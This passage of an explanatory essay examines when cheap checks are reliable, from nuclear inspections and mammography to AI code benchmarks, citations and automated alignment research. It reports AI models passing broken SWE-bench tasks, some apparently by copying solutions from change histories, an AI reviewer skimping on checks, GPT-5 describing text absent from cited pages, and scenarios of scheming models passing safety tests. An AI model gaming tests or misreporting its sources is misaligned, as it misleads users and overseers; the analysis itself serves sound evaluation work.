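Even after regaining access, inspectors might not be able to account for all the material. Suppose they find 400 kg of the 440.9 kg. The missing 41 kg, which could contain almost one significant quantity, might be under rubble or in a hidden store. Inspectors could have used unbroken seals and camera records to determine which. Without those, they would have to search the ruins and rely on the state's explanation.

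In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In the inspection game, a referral adds to the penalty for refusing to cooperate. But the game also assumes that a state that complies will be left in peace, which Iran disputes. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and attacks followed IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has little reason to let inspectors in.

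### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

In a disarmament treaty, a state might have to show that an object it presents for dismantling is a genuine nuclear warhead without letting the inspector learn how it works. Earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, equipment that measures the warhead but hides the sensitive data from the inspector. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such equipment is complex and difficult to certify. The inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged the equipment, and the state has to be sure that the equipment does not leak secrets.

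Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method that hides the design without such a barrier. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) explain that such a proof reveals only that a claim is valid, and that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the concept in the 1980s.

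The inspector compares the test object with a reference warhead. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and reaches an array of detectors, producing an image that would normally reveal the design. Before the measurement, the host secretly loads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total. If the total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead would add 1,200 counts at one detector, the host loads that detector with 3,800. With a genuine warhead, every detector then ends at 5,000, apart from random variation, and the image is blank. If the host has removed material from the object, some totals will differ from 5,000 and a pattern will appear.

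A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit a fake, so the host must prepare two detector arrays, and the inspector chooses at random which one to use on which object. If the host prepared one array for the genuine reference and the other for a fake, the inspector will swap them half the time, and both images will show a pattern. If both arrays suit the same object, the other object will always give a pattern. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. As in Freivalds' test, each new random choice halves the chance that a cheat succeeds.

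The 2014 results came from calculations. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues later ran an experiment that, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*, showed they could compare objects without revealing sensitive information. Even if the method works equally well on warheads, it shows only that the test object matches the reference, so two identical fakes would pass every round. The inspector needs another reason to trust the reference, such as having picked it at random from missiles in service and watched it since.

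### Blind trials of ultrasonic inspection

Nobody knows what share of diversions the IAEA misses, since an undetected diversion does not appear in any record. Engineers who inspect nuclear reactors can measure their miss rate directly by planting flaws in test pieces. They check the pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the fuel, because a crack in it can be dangerous. To find cracks, they send pulses of ultrasound into the steel and record the echoes. The international PISC trials (Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components) tested how well inspectors do this.

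The first round, PISC I, gave somewhat poor results for inspections that followed the standard American code. Crutzen's *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test* describes the second round, in which 50 teams from 15 countries examined four steel assemblies over two and a half years. The assemblies contained 120 defects, most of them made to imitate damage that occurs in service. The organisers then cut the assemblies open and compared the teams' reports with the actual defects.

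Performance depended heavily on the procedure. Teams that followed the American code reported an echo only if it was stronger than a set fraction of a reference signal. Lowering the fraction from 50 to 20 per cent improved both the detection of defects and the rejection of unacceptably large ones. But a vessel built and approved under the old threshold will produce many new indications under the lower one, and engineers have to spend time on each. Crutzen suggests that the high sensitivity may have to be limited to the parts of the vessel that matter most for its strength.

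Combining probes helped because they missed different defects. Probes angled at 45 and 70 degrees complemented each other and together did about as well as a larger set that included them. Adding more probes could raise performance by a few per cent, but it also meant rejecting acceptable steel. Some special procedures combined standard and advanced techniques and achieved nearly perfect results. Most needed highly qualified staff and several weeks to process the data, although one team with routine experience scanned a complicated assembly in less than an hour and still did well.

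Finding a defect was often easier than judging its size. The hardest case was a smooth, sharp-edged crack at least 25 mm high near the vessel's inner lining, which teams could mistake for a smaller one. Crutzen tested what would happen if inspectors added a safety margin to every reported size. Three procedures in the spirit of the American code never rejected all the dangerous defects, however large the margin, because inspectors cannot add a margin to a defect they have not found. The special procedures rejected them all with a margin of only 3 to 6 mm.

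These figures come from good conditions, since the teams worked mostly in laboratories and on artificial defects, though the echoes from the most realistic defects resembled those from real fatigue cracks. Inspectors in the United States now have to pass blind tests before they examine reactor components. *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2018), a study by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, found that inspectors detected defects very well in the tests for reactor vessels. However, in a later trial on welds between different metals, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, found that performance varied greatly between teams.

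Passing a test is also weak evidence that an inspector will find flaws in components that differ from the test piece. In March 2012, inspectors at the North Anna plant in Virginia missed at least five flaws in a steam generator. They had trained on a mock-up that, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections*, differed from the real one in ways that caused problems in both the inspection and the analysis.

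## What makes a cheap check reliable?

Checks also fail for reasons other than an unrepresentative mock-up like the one at North Anna. The failures in mathematics, medicine and nuclear inspection, and the checks that worked, suggest seven conditions for relying on a cheap check.

| Condition | A check that meets it | A check that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification captures what matters | Freivalds' test, because the user wants to know exactly whether *AB* = *C* | Lean's kernel, when the formal statement differs from the intended theorem |
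| The producer must supply evidence that is cheap to check | Lean, which requires a proof object | Second reading of mammograms, because an all-clear comes with no evidence |
| The miss rate does not rise with the producer's skill | Freivalds' test, whose bound holds for every producer | Reading AI-written proofs that sound equally confident at every step |
| The checker's misses are not the producer's | Lean, which exposed gaps in Enomoto's paper | Reviews of the same paper by the AI models that wrote its proofs |
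| The check is complete, or random and unpredictable | Opening randomly chosen containers in a plutonium store | Inspections in Iraq before 1991, which covered only declared sites |
| Someone has measured the miss rate on known errors | Blind trials on steel with planted defects | The Kepler referees' 99 per cent certainty |
| A rejection leads to a stronger check or a repair | Breast screening, where a recalled woman has further scans | AI Consult in Nairobi, where clinicians ignored 23 per cent of the red warnings that experts reviewed |

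Checking more carefully doesn't help if the specification leaves out something the user cares about, as when reviewers grade a clinic's notes but not its patients' health. Requiring evidence moves work from the checker to the producer, who often already knows why the output is right.

A partial check has to be unpredictable because a dishonest producer will put errors where nobody looks. Honest producers make errors there too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python programs with an AI coding agent and planted defects in some of the agent's code. Some defects broke a requirement but passed the automatic tests. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality, but participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of the 71 tasks with these defects.

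A check can sometimes do without one of the seven conditions if it is strong on another. Breast screening, for example, has no certificates but has a measured miss rate and good follow-up tests. If a check has neither a proven bound nor a measured miss rate, its users can't know how reliable it is, even if it meets every other condition.

### Accepted errors and false alarms

Suppose a producer makes 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. A checker with a miss rate of 30 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent accepts 30 of the wrong outputs and 810 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 840 accepted outputs, 3.6 per cent are wrong. The checker flags the other 160, of which 70 (44 per cent) are wrong.

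In general, if *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = *wm* / (*wm* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*))

share of alarms that are right = *w*(1 − *m*) / (*w*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *w*)*f*).

Both shares depend on the producer as well as the checker. In the table below, the false alarm rate stays at 10 per cent while the other two numbers vary.

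| Per 1,000 outputs | 10% wrong, 30% of errors missed | 1% wrong, 30% of errors missed | 2% wrong, 70% of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 | 3 | 14 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 810 | 891 | 882 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 3.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 70 | 7 | 6 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 90 | 99 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 44% | 7% | 6% |

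When only 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, the checker is as good as before, but a person who follows up its alarms finds nothing wrong about 14 times out of 15. Hospital staff work under similar conditions. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80 to 99 per cent of patient-monitor alarms were false or clinically insignificant, and describes staff who silence, ignore or disable them. In one study reviewed in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93 per cent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Ignoring a correct alarm has the same result as missing the error, so a checker and the person responding to it can together miss a much higher share of errors than the checker alone.

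A check can be more reliable if it raises fewer alarms. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 people who used a monitor's default settings with 15 whose settings matched the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. But a checker with a higher alarm threshold usually misses more errors, unless it also gets better at telling errors from correct work.

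### Why people miss rare errors

The arithmetic depends on the miss rate staying at 30 per cent when errors become rare. For human checkers it probably rises. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an American hospital over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of the images the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half the images showed cancer, and missed only 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in normal work.

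The two settings differed in other ways. In the second, the radiologists knew that no patient's care depended on their answers. That would more plausibly have made them less careful, but they still did better.

Laboratory experiments show the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for rare and common targets. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which may mean that some studies with weak results were never published.

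Telling people after every decision whether they were right made the shift larger. Almost all of that feedback confirmed there was nothing to find, which probably strengthened their expectation that the next case would be clear too. Checkers can learn from feedback about their misses, but constant confirmation that cases were clear seems to make them less alert.

The evidence that planting extra errors keeps checkers alert is mixed at best. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers detected no more cancers with inserted test cases than with double reading. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's previous program had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. These numbers are small, and across all the tasks participants did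 no better after a visible failure than before one.

### When the producer improves

A stronger producer makes fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to find. In the right-hand column of the table above, the producer errs 2 per cent of the time and the checker misses 70 per cent of its errors. Users are still better off than with the weaker producer, because 1.6 per cent of the accepted outputs are wrong instead of 3.6 per cent.

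The check now contributes much less. It used to reduce the share of wrong outputs from 10 to 3.6 per cent. Now it reduces that share from 2 to 1.6 per cent, and it rejects 98 correct outputs to catch 6 wrong ones. If the miss rate rose to 90 per cent, the checker would accept wrong and correct outputs equally often, so its verdict would carry no information. A user who looked only at the share of accepted outputs that were wrong might not notice, because that share would still be 2 per cent.

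The miss rate can also rise because the checker spends less time on a producer with a good record. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows that this can be sensible. In its main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, and a search of *t* minutes misses it with probability exp(−*t*/5). An error that the checker finds takes 10 minutes to repair, while one that gets through takes up 600 minutes. Another minute of searching saves time on average only while the chance that the draft contains an error the checker has not yet found is above 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent.

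If 10 per cent of drafts are wrong, the checker should therefore search for about 12 minutes, and will miss 8.5 per cent of the errors. If 2 per cent are wrong, the checker should stop after about 4 minutes, and will miss 42 per cent. In both cases 0.85 per cent of the drafts go out with an error. The better producer saves eight minutes of checking per draft but doesn't make the final product more reliable. The final error rate begins to fall only when fewer than 0.85 per cent of drafts are wrong to begin with, and by then checking is no longer worth the time.

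This calculation assumes that the checker knows the producer's error rate. Lijo tested what happens when a checker overestimates the producer, using the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker. The model reviewed short financial briefs containing nine figures each and could look up the source of any figure. The instructions set a cost for each lookup and for errors that got through. In 30 per cent of the briefs, one figure was wrong.

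When the model's instructions gave the true error rate for the drafts, it let no wrong figure through in 40 reviews. When they gave a rate of 3 per cent for the same drafts, it looked up about seven fewer figures on average, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up such a line. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified did not solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the record was unverified and then checked nothing.

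The experiment used only one reviewing model and was designed to detect large effects, so it is weak evidence of how common this behaviour is. But it shows how a miss rate can rise without the errors becoming harder to see.

### Shared blind spots

Adding checkers helps less when some errors are undetectable to all of them. If three checkers each miss 30 per cent of errors, independently of one another, all three miss an error with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. Now suppose that none of the three can detect a particular kind of error, which makes up 5 per cent of the total, and that they miss 2.7 per cent of the rest. Together they then miss about 7.6 per cent of all errors.

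For *k* checkers who each miss a share *m* of the visible errors, and a share *b* of errors that lie in a shared blind spot, the share of errors that gets through is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*ᵏ.

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't change. Five checkers let through 5.2 per cent of the errors, and adding more can't bring the total below 5 per cent. In *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, Gutiérrez (2026) derives this formula for AI critics that review one another's work and concludes that only something new, such as other evidence, human expertise or a formal check, can reduce the blind spot.

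Each added checker also raises false alarms. If any one checker can reject an output, and each independently rejects 10 per cent of correct outputs, three checkers together reject 27 per cent of them and ten reject 65 per cent. Beyond the first few, additional checkers reject more correct outputs but catch almost no more errors.

Testing the checkers one at a time would hardly reveal a blind spot, because each checker in the example misses 33.5 per cent of all errors with the blind spot and 30 per cent without it. Testing all three on the same 1,000 wrong outputs would reveal it. About 76 would get past all of them, compared with only 27 for independent checkers that each miss 30 per cent. The Danish screening figures revealed an overlap between radiologists in the same way. For language models, researchers can measure how often different models make the same mistake.

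Gutiérrez's full formula also allows for failed repairs. Suppose the three checkers flag errors as before, but one flagged error in five survives because the repair fails or nobody attempts it. Then 26 per cent of all errors remain, more than three times as many as when every flagged error is corrected. Making sure that someone acts on flagged errors would then do far more good than adding a fourth checker.

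### Measuring the miss rate

A checker's confidence is a poor measure of whether the check worked. In the coding experiment, participants rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had left a hidden defect in the code. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on these tasks and 10.8 minutes on the ones where they fixed the defect, so time spent was a better guide than confidence.

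Planting known errors gives a direct estimate of a checker's miss rate, but a precise estimate requires many planted errors. The 15 misses among 50 cancers in the hospital experiment are compatible with a true miss rate from about 18 to 45 per cent. A checker who catches all of *n* planted errors could still have a miss rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent therefore requires about 60 planted errors, all of them caught, and showing that it is below 1 per cent requires about 300.

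The planted errors must also resemble the real ones in kind and frequency. When Lijo's AI reviewer could look up at least one line, it caught 89 per cent of the errors in which a figure belonged to another company, but only 44 to 67 per cent of the other kinds. A test made up mostly of the easy kind would have overstated how many errors the reviewer catches. In the hospital experiment, radiologists missed 30 per cent of cancers in their daily work, but a test in which half the images showed cancer would have suggested a miss rate of 12 per cent. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to audit their radiologists.

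Blind spots are the hardest part to measure with planted errors, because someone has to think of each error before planting it. Errors found later by other means, such as interval cancers or gaps that a formal proof exposes, are therefore especially useful.

### The two-threshold rule

A cheap check does not have to settle every case. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a system with two checks. The cheap one gives each output a score between 0 and 1. The expensive one, such as a human expert, gives a verdict that they treat as correct. Their rule accepts outputs with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the uncertain ones in between to the expensive check.

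To see where the thresholds come from, suppose the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80 per cent of outputs scored 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Suppose also that the expensive check costs 1 dollar, accepting a wrong output costs 20 dollars and rejecting a correct one costs 5 dollars. Accepting an output with score *s* costs 20(1 − *s*) dollars on average, which is less than 1 dollar if *s* is above 0.95. Rejecting it costs 5*s* dollars on average, which is less than 1 dollar if *s* is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.95, running the expensive check costs least. Kiyani and colleagues prove that with calibrated scores, some rule of this form is optimal whatever the penalties.

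The scores also have to be informative. If 90 per cent of outputs are correct, a checker that gives every output a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but in the example it would send them all to the expensive check. The rule saves money only if many scores are close to 0 or 1.

Real scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also propose an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The user chooses a maximum miss rate, say 5 per cent. Whenever the strong check finds a wrong output, the algorithm raises the upper threshold by 0.95 of a step if the output's score on the weak check was above it, and otherwise lowers it by 0.05 of a step. These changes balance when exactly 5 per cent of the wrong outputs score above the threshold. The lower threshold controls the false alarm rate in a similar way.

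If the algorithm accepted every high-scoring output without further checking, it would never learn which of them were wrong. It therefore also sends a random sample of the clear cases to the expensive check, and gives these more weight in the adjustment to make up for the ones it did not sample. As with the random inspections of nuclear stores, any output may get a closer look, however high its score.

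With these random checks, the algorithm keeps both error rates below the chosen limits plus some slack, with a probability that the user also chooses. The proof assumes nothing about the questions, the producer or the quality of the cheap check. If the cheap check is bad, more cases go to the expensive one, but the bound still holds.

However, the slack can be large. If the algorithm samples one clear case in ten and the user wants 95 per cent confidence, sampling alone adds about 31 percentage points of slack after 1,000 wrong outputs. This falls to 3 points only after 100,000 wrong outputs, and a producer with a 1 per cent error rate would take 10 million outputs to reach that number. But the bound describes the worst case, and in the experiments both error rates settled near their limit of 15 per cent.

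The number of expensive checks saved depended on the task. In one test, a language model solved small sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. With the expensive check at every step, it solved 44.2 per cent of the puzzles, using 5.32 expensive checks per puzzle. With the algorithm, it solved 43.1 per cent using 2.87, and with the cheap check alone it solved 33.6 per cent. The cheap scores were less decisive on the hardest mathematics problems in the study, where the algorithm reached 60 per cent accuracy with 2 expensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5 per cent with 2.8.

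The guarantee covers only the average over all outputs, as Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge. If the limit is 5 per cent, the system could accept every wrong answer about one subject, provided that subject accounted for no more than 5 per cent of the errors. The guarantee also measures the cheap check against the expensive one. If an expert approves a wrong output, the algorithm records it as correct, so errors that both checks miss do not count towards the limit.

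## Which answers of a conversational model can be checked cheaply?

The two-threshold rule falls back on a more laborious check, but no such check exists for much of what a conversational model writes. People ask the same model to solve equations, repair software, summarise medical research and advise them on their savings. How easily they can check its answer depends mainly on whether the task has an exact specification and whether the model can supply a certificate. The blog post *LLM verification* recommends asking a model for an answer together with a way to verify it. The table shows how this might work for different requests and roughly how much effort each check would take.

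| Output | Possible certificate | Cost of checking | What the check cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution of an equation | The solution itself, which the user can substitute into the equation | Seconds | Whether there are other solutions |
| A repair to a program | Tests that the repaired program passes | Seconds to run the tests, often hours to write them | How the program behaves on other inputs |
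| A claim that a drug prevents strokes | A quotation from a study, with the page number | Minutes per claim | Whether other studies found no effect |
| A legal argument that a contract is void | Numbered steps, with the authority for each | Hours of a lawyer's time | Whether a court has ruled the other way |
| Advice to pay off a mortgage early | The calculation and a list of the facts assumed | Minutes for the sums, years for the outcome | Whether the model overlooked something about the user |
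| An assessment that a new AI model is safe | Experiments, with reasons why they bear on the question | Weeks or more of experts' time | Whether all the experiments share a mistaken assumption |

Nobody can find the things in the last column just by reading the answer closely. Suppose a user asks for the solutions of 2*x*² − 5*x* − 3 = 0 and the model gives *x* = 3. Substituting 3 gives 18 − 15 − 3 = 0, which confirms that 3 is a solution but doesn't reveal that −1/2 is one too. A user who knows that such equations can have two solutions will look for the other one. Someone reading a summary of medical research has no similar rule for how many relevant studies it should mention.

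### Tests that reject correct code

Tests are a good certificate only if they match what the program should do. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare their models, shows how hard this is. Each problem comes from a fault that programmers reported and repaired in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the old code, writes a repair, and passes if the repaired code passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems to select the 500.

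OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent) had flaws that could make the tests reject correct solutions. In 49 of these, the tests required the code to be written in a particular way. For example, one hidden test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 26, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One problem, as described, was to fix a function that missed a solution of certain equations, but its tests also covered two other faults.

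OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole set. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share for the whole set would be 16.4 per cent. Choosing often-failed problems also made the audit better at finding tests that reject correct repairs than tests that accept wrong ones. Tests that accept wrong repairs make a problem easier to pass, so most problems with such tests were probably among the other 362.

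OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgements, classing 200 as broken (27.4 per cent of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number of broken tasks at 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

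The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* estimates, from an audit of the entire set, that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimates, partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests accept incomplete repairs. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to roughly 25 and 23 per cent.

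The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If the engineers were right that 34.1 per cent are broken, the model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14 per cent of the whole set. It may have made incomplete repairs that the tests accepted, guessed what the hidden tests required, or memorised the original repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Code that passes a faulty test meets the wrong specification, as does a proof of a misformalised theorem.

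### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation can serve as a certificate for a factual claim because it points the reader to a source. Confirming that the source exists is easy, but checking whether it supports the claim takes longer. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports answering 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim only 39 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

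These figures may be too harsh. Another AI model judged whether the cited page supported the claim, and when the model was uncertain, it counted the claim as unsupported. A citation at the end of a passage also had to support every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions another benchmark, on which cited pages supported the claims 78 to 94 per cent of the time.

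In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that nearly all the citations it examined pointed to real papers. Two AI judges that read the titles and abstracts rated 15.9 and 10.6 per cent of these papers, respectively, as not supporting the claim. Many others supported it only in part. For DeepSeek-V4, the model with the most citations, 41 per cent of the papers fully supported the claim and 46 per cent partly did. Estimates of how often citations fail range from 6 per cent to more than half, depending on the questions, the model and whether partial support counts.

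A report based on a longer search can be less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of its claims that the cited page supported fell from 79 to 17 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who checked only those things would not have noticed the decline.

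AI models are also unreliable at checking citations. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with access to web search judged whether 100 references were valid, and half of the references were. The models were right 38 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Looking up a reference in a database is a better way to check whether it exists.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models notice that a real source does not support a claim. He took citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them, then gave each of 14 model set-ups the passage and the text of the cited page or case. When he substituted an unrelated case, the models noticed at least 93 per cent of the time. When he changed only the page number, they noticed 37 to 61 per cent of the time in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs.

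In one example, a passage cites a judgment for the point that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371, where the judgment discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page explicitly makes the point about context. For about two-thirds of the wrong page numbers it missed, its explanation referred to text that was not on the page.

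Many of the passages quoted the judgment word for word. In 92 per cent of the cases where GPT-5 missed a wrong page number in such a passage, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. An ordinary text search would have caught these errors, which is a good reason to ask a model for exact quotations. But a search cannot show whether a real quotation means something different in context.

When told to verify that the specific page supported the claim, GPT-5 caught 69 per cent of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 56 per cent, but its false alarm rate rose from 12 to 17 per cent. If one citation in ten had the wrong page, only about a third of its alarms would be correct, even at the lower false alarm rate. Newer models may do better. Some of the altered citations may have supported the claim by chance, since three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84 to 88 per cent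 of the time.

People often don't look at the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine conversational systems. Click and hover rates for references stayed below 25 per cent for every system, yet most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. The study was small and used systems from 2025, but the students were explicitly told to judge accuracy, which most users are not.

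How quickly and accurately people check an answer depends on the form of the evidence they are given. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people check answers that an AI model had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had three passages picked by a keyword search, and some had an AI model's explanation of the answer. The passages and the explanations both saved time. People judged about as accurately with the passages as with the full article, but those who read the explanations caught fewer errors. The model that wrote the explanations had instructions to justify the answer, so the result may not hold for more balanced explanations.

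### Arguments and advice

A long argument is easier to check if its author numbers the steps and states what each one relies on. But a reader still has to check every step, and small risks of error add up. If each of 30 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 74% chance of being right.

Checking every step of an argument does not reveal what it leaves out. *LLM verification* suggests having AI models verify that the citations in a legal memo are accurate. A lawyer could confirm every citation and still lose the case because the memo omitted a ruling that went the other way. To find that ruling, the lawyer has to search the case law, which is much of the work of writing the memo. Irons and colleagues cite evidence that people check faster with excerpts than by searching the full text, but miss more key information.

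Advice also often lacks an agreed specification. If a model advises someone to use their savings to pay off a mortgage, a calculator can confirm how much interest this saves. Whether it is a good idea also depends on how secure their job is and how soon they may need the money. A list of the facts the model assumed is a useful partial certificate, because users can check it against their own circumstances. But they may not notice when the list omits a relevant fact, and they may never find out how the other choice would have turned out.

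### Crisp and fuzzy research tasks

If AI systems take over alignment research, as Leike proposed, people will eventually have to check those systems' assessments of whether the next AI model is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that such an assessment could be convincing but disastrously wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They focus on whether the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal.

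Bowkis and colleagues follow Leike in distinguishing crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks, while deciding what a paper's results imply is a fuzzy one. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because people then repeatedly approve the same errors.

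In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. They eventually abandoned the idea because of experiments and Einstein's special relativity. Scientists often correct their errors this way, but a mistaken belief that a powerful AI model is safe may come to light only after the developer has released the model. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from it about the powerful model.

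Checkers also have to combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming, that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the probability of scheming is initially 50 per cent, and each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten about once in 1,000 times, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 per cent.

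If there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a scheming model would pass every test in that case, the probability of scheming after ten passes is still about 9 per cent. More papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it, just as adding checkers does not help when they all miss the same errors. Each paper may be correct given its assumptions, so reviewers who read them one at a time could find nothing wrong.

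Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be a bigger problem when copies of one AI model do the research than when people do, because the copies have the same training. AI systems can also produce more papers than people have time to review carefully, and may make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an AI system doing research might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Training these systems to earn human approval could make their remaining errors even harder to spot. An AI system could pick a few key papers for people to study closely, but people would then have to trust its choice.

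### Splitting fuzzy work into checkable parts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more hopeful case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an April 2025 essay that the Institute's paper cites. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. What he calls normal science relies on experiments and predictions, and he thinks people have a good record of judging it. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, only by thinking and arguing, and he considers their record there much weaker. Relativity is not conceptual research in his sense, because experiments and mathematics could test it.

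Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science. AI systems could do this part first, and people could then use large amounts of it to develop and test better ways of evaluating the rest. One method is to split an evaluation into smaller tasks for people and AI systems. For a claim that a model is honest, separate checkers could check whether the experiment ran as described, whether the statistics are right and whether the claim correctly predicts the results of new tests. He also wants to study how AI systems behave on tasks that people can check well, to learn how far to trust them on other tasks. His plan requires people to evaluate research as good as the best human experts produce, which is easier than evaluating much better research.

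He admits that splitting may not help much with hard questions. A large team of untrained online workers probably could not evaluate new research in string theory, even if each checked only a small piece. Bowkis and colleagues agree that splitting helps when each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but point out that some pieces will remain fuzzy. In the example, someone still has to decide how much the tests reveal about the model's behaviour after release. Someone also has to combine the answers, and existing methods do not deal well with answers that share assumptions.

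Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because it combines many kinds of evidence. He is cautiously optimistic that building AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers will not require major conceptual advances. His argument is therefore stronger for the individual experiments than for the final assessment, where the most dangerous errors are likely to occur, according to the Institute's paper.

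Experiments could help show who is right. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team use AI to try to find them. This would measure how often the second team misses the planted errors, but not how often it would miss mistaken assumptions that the whole field shares.

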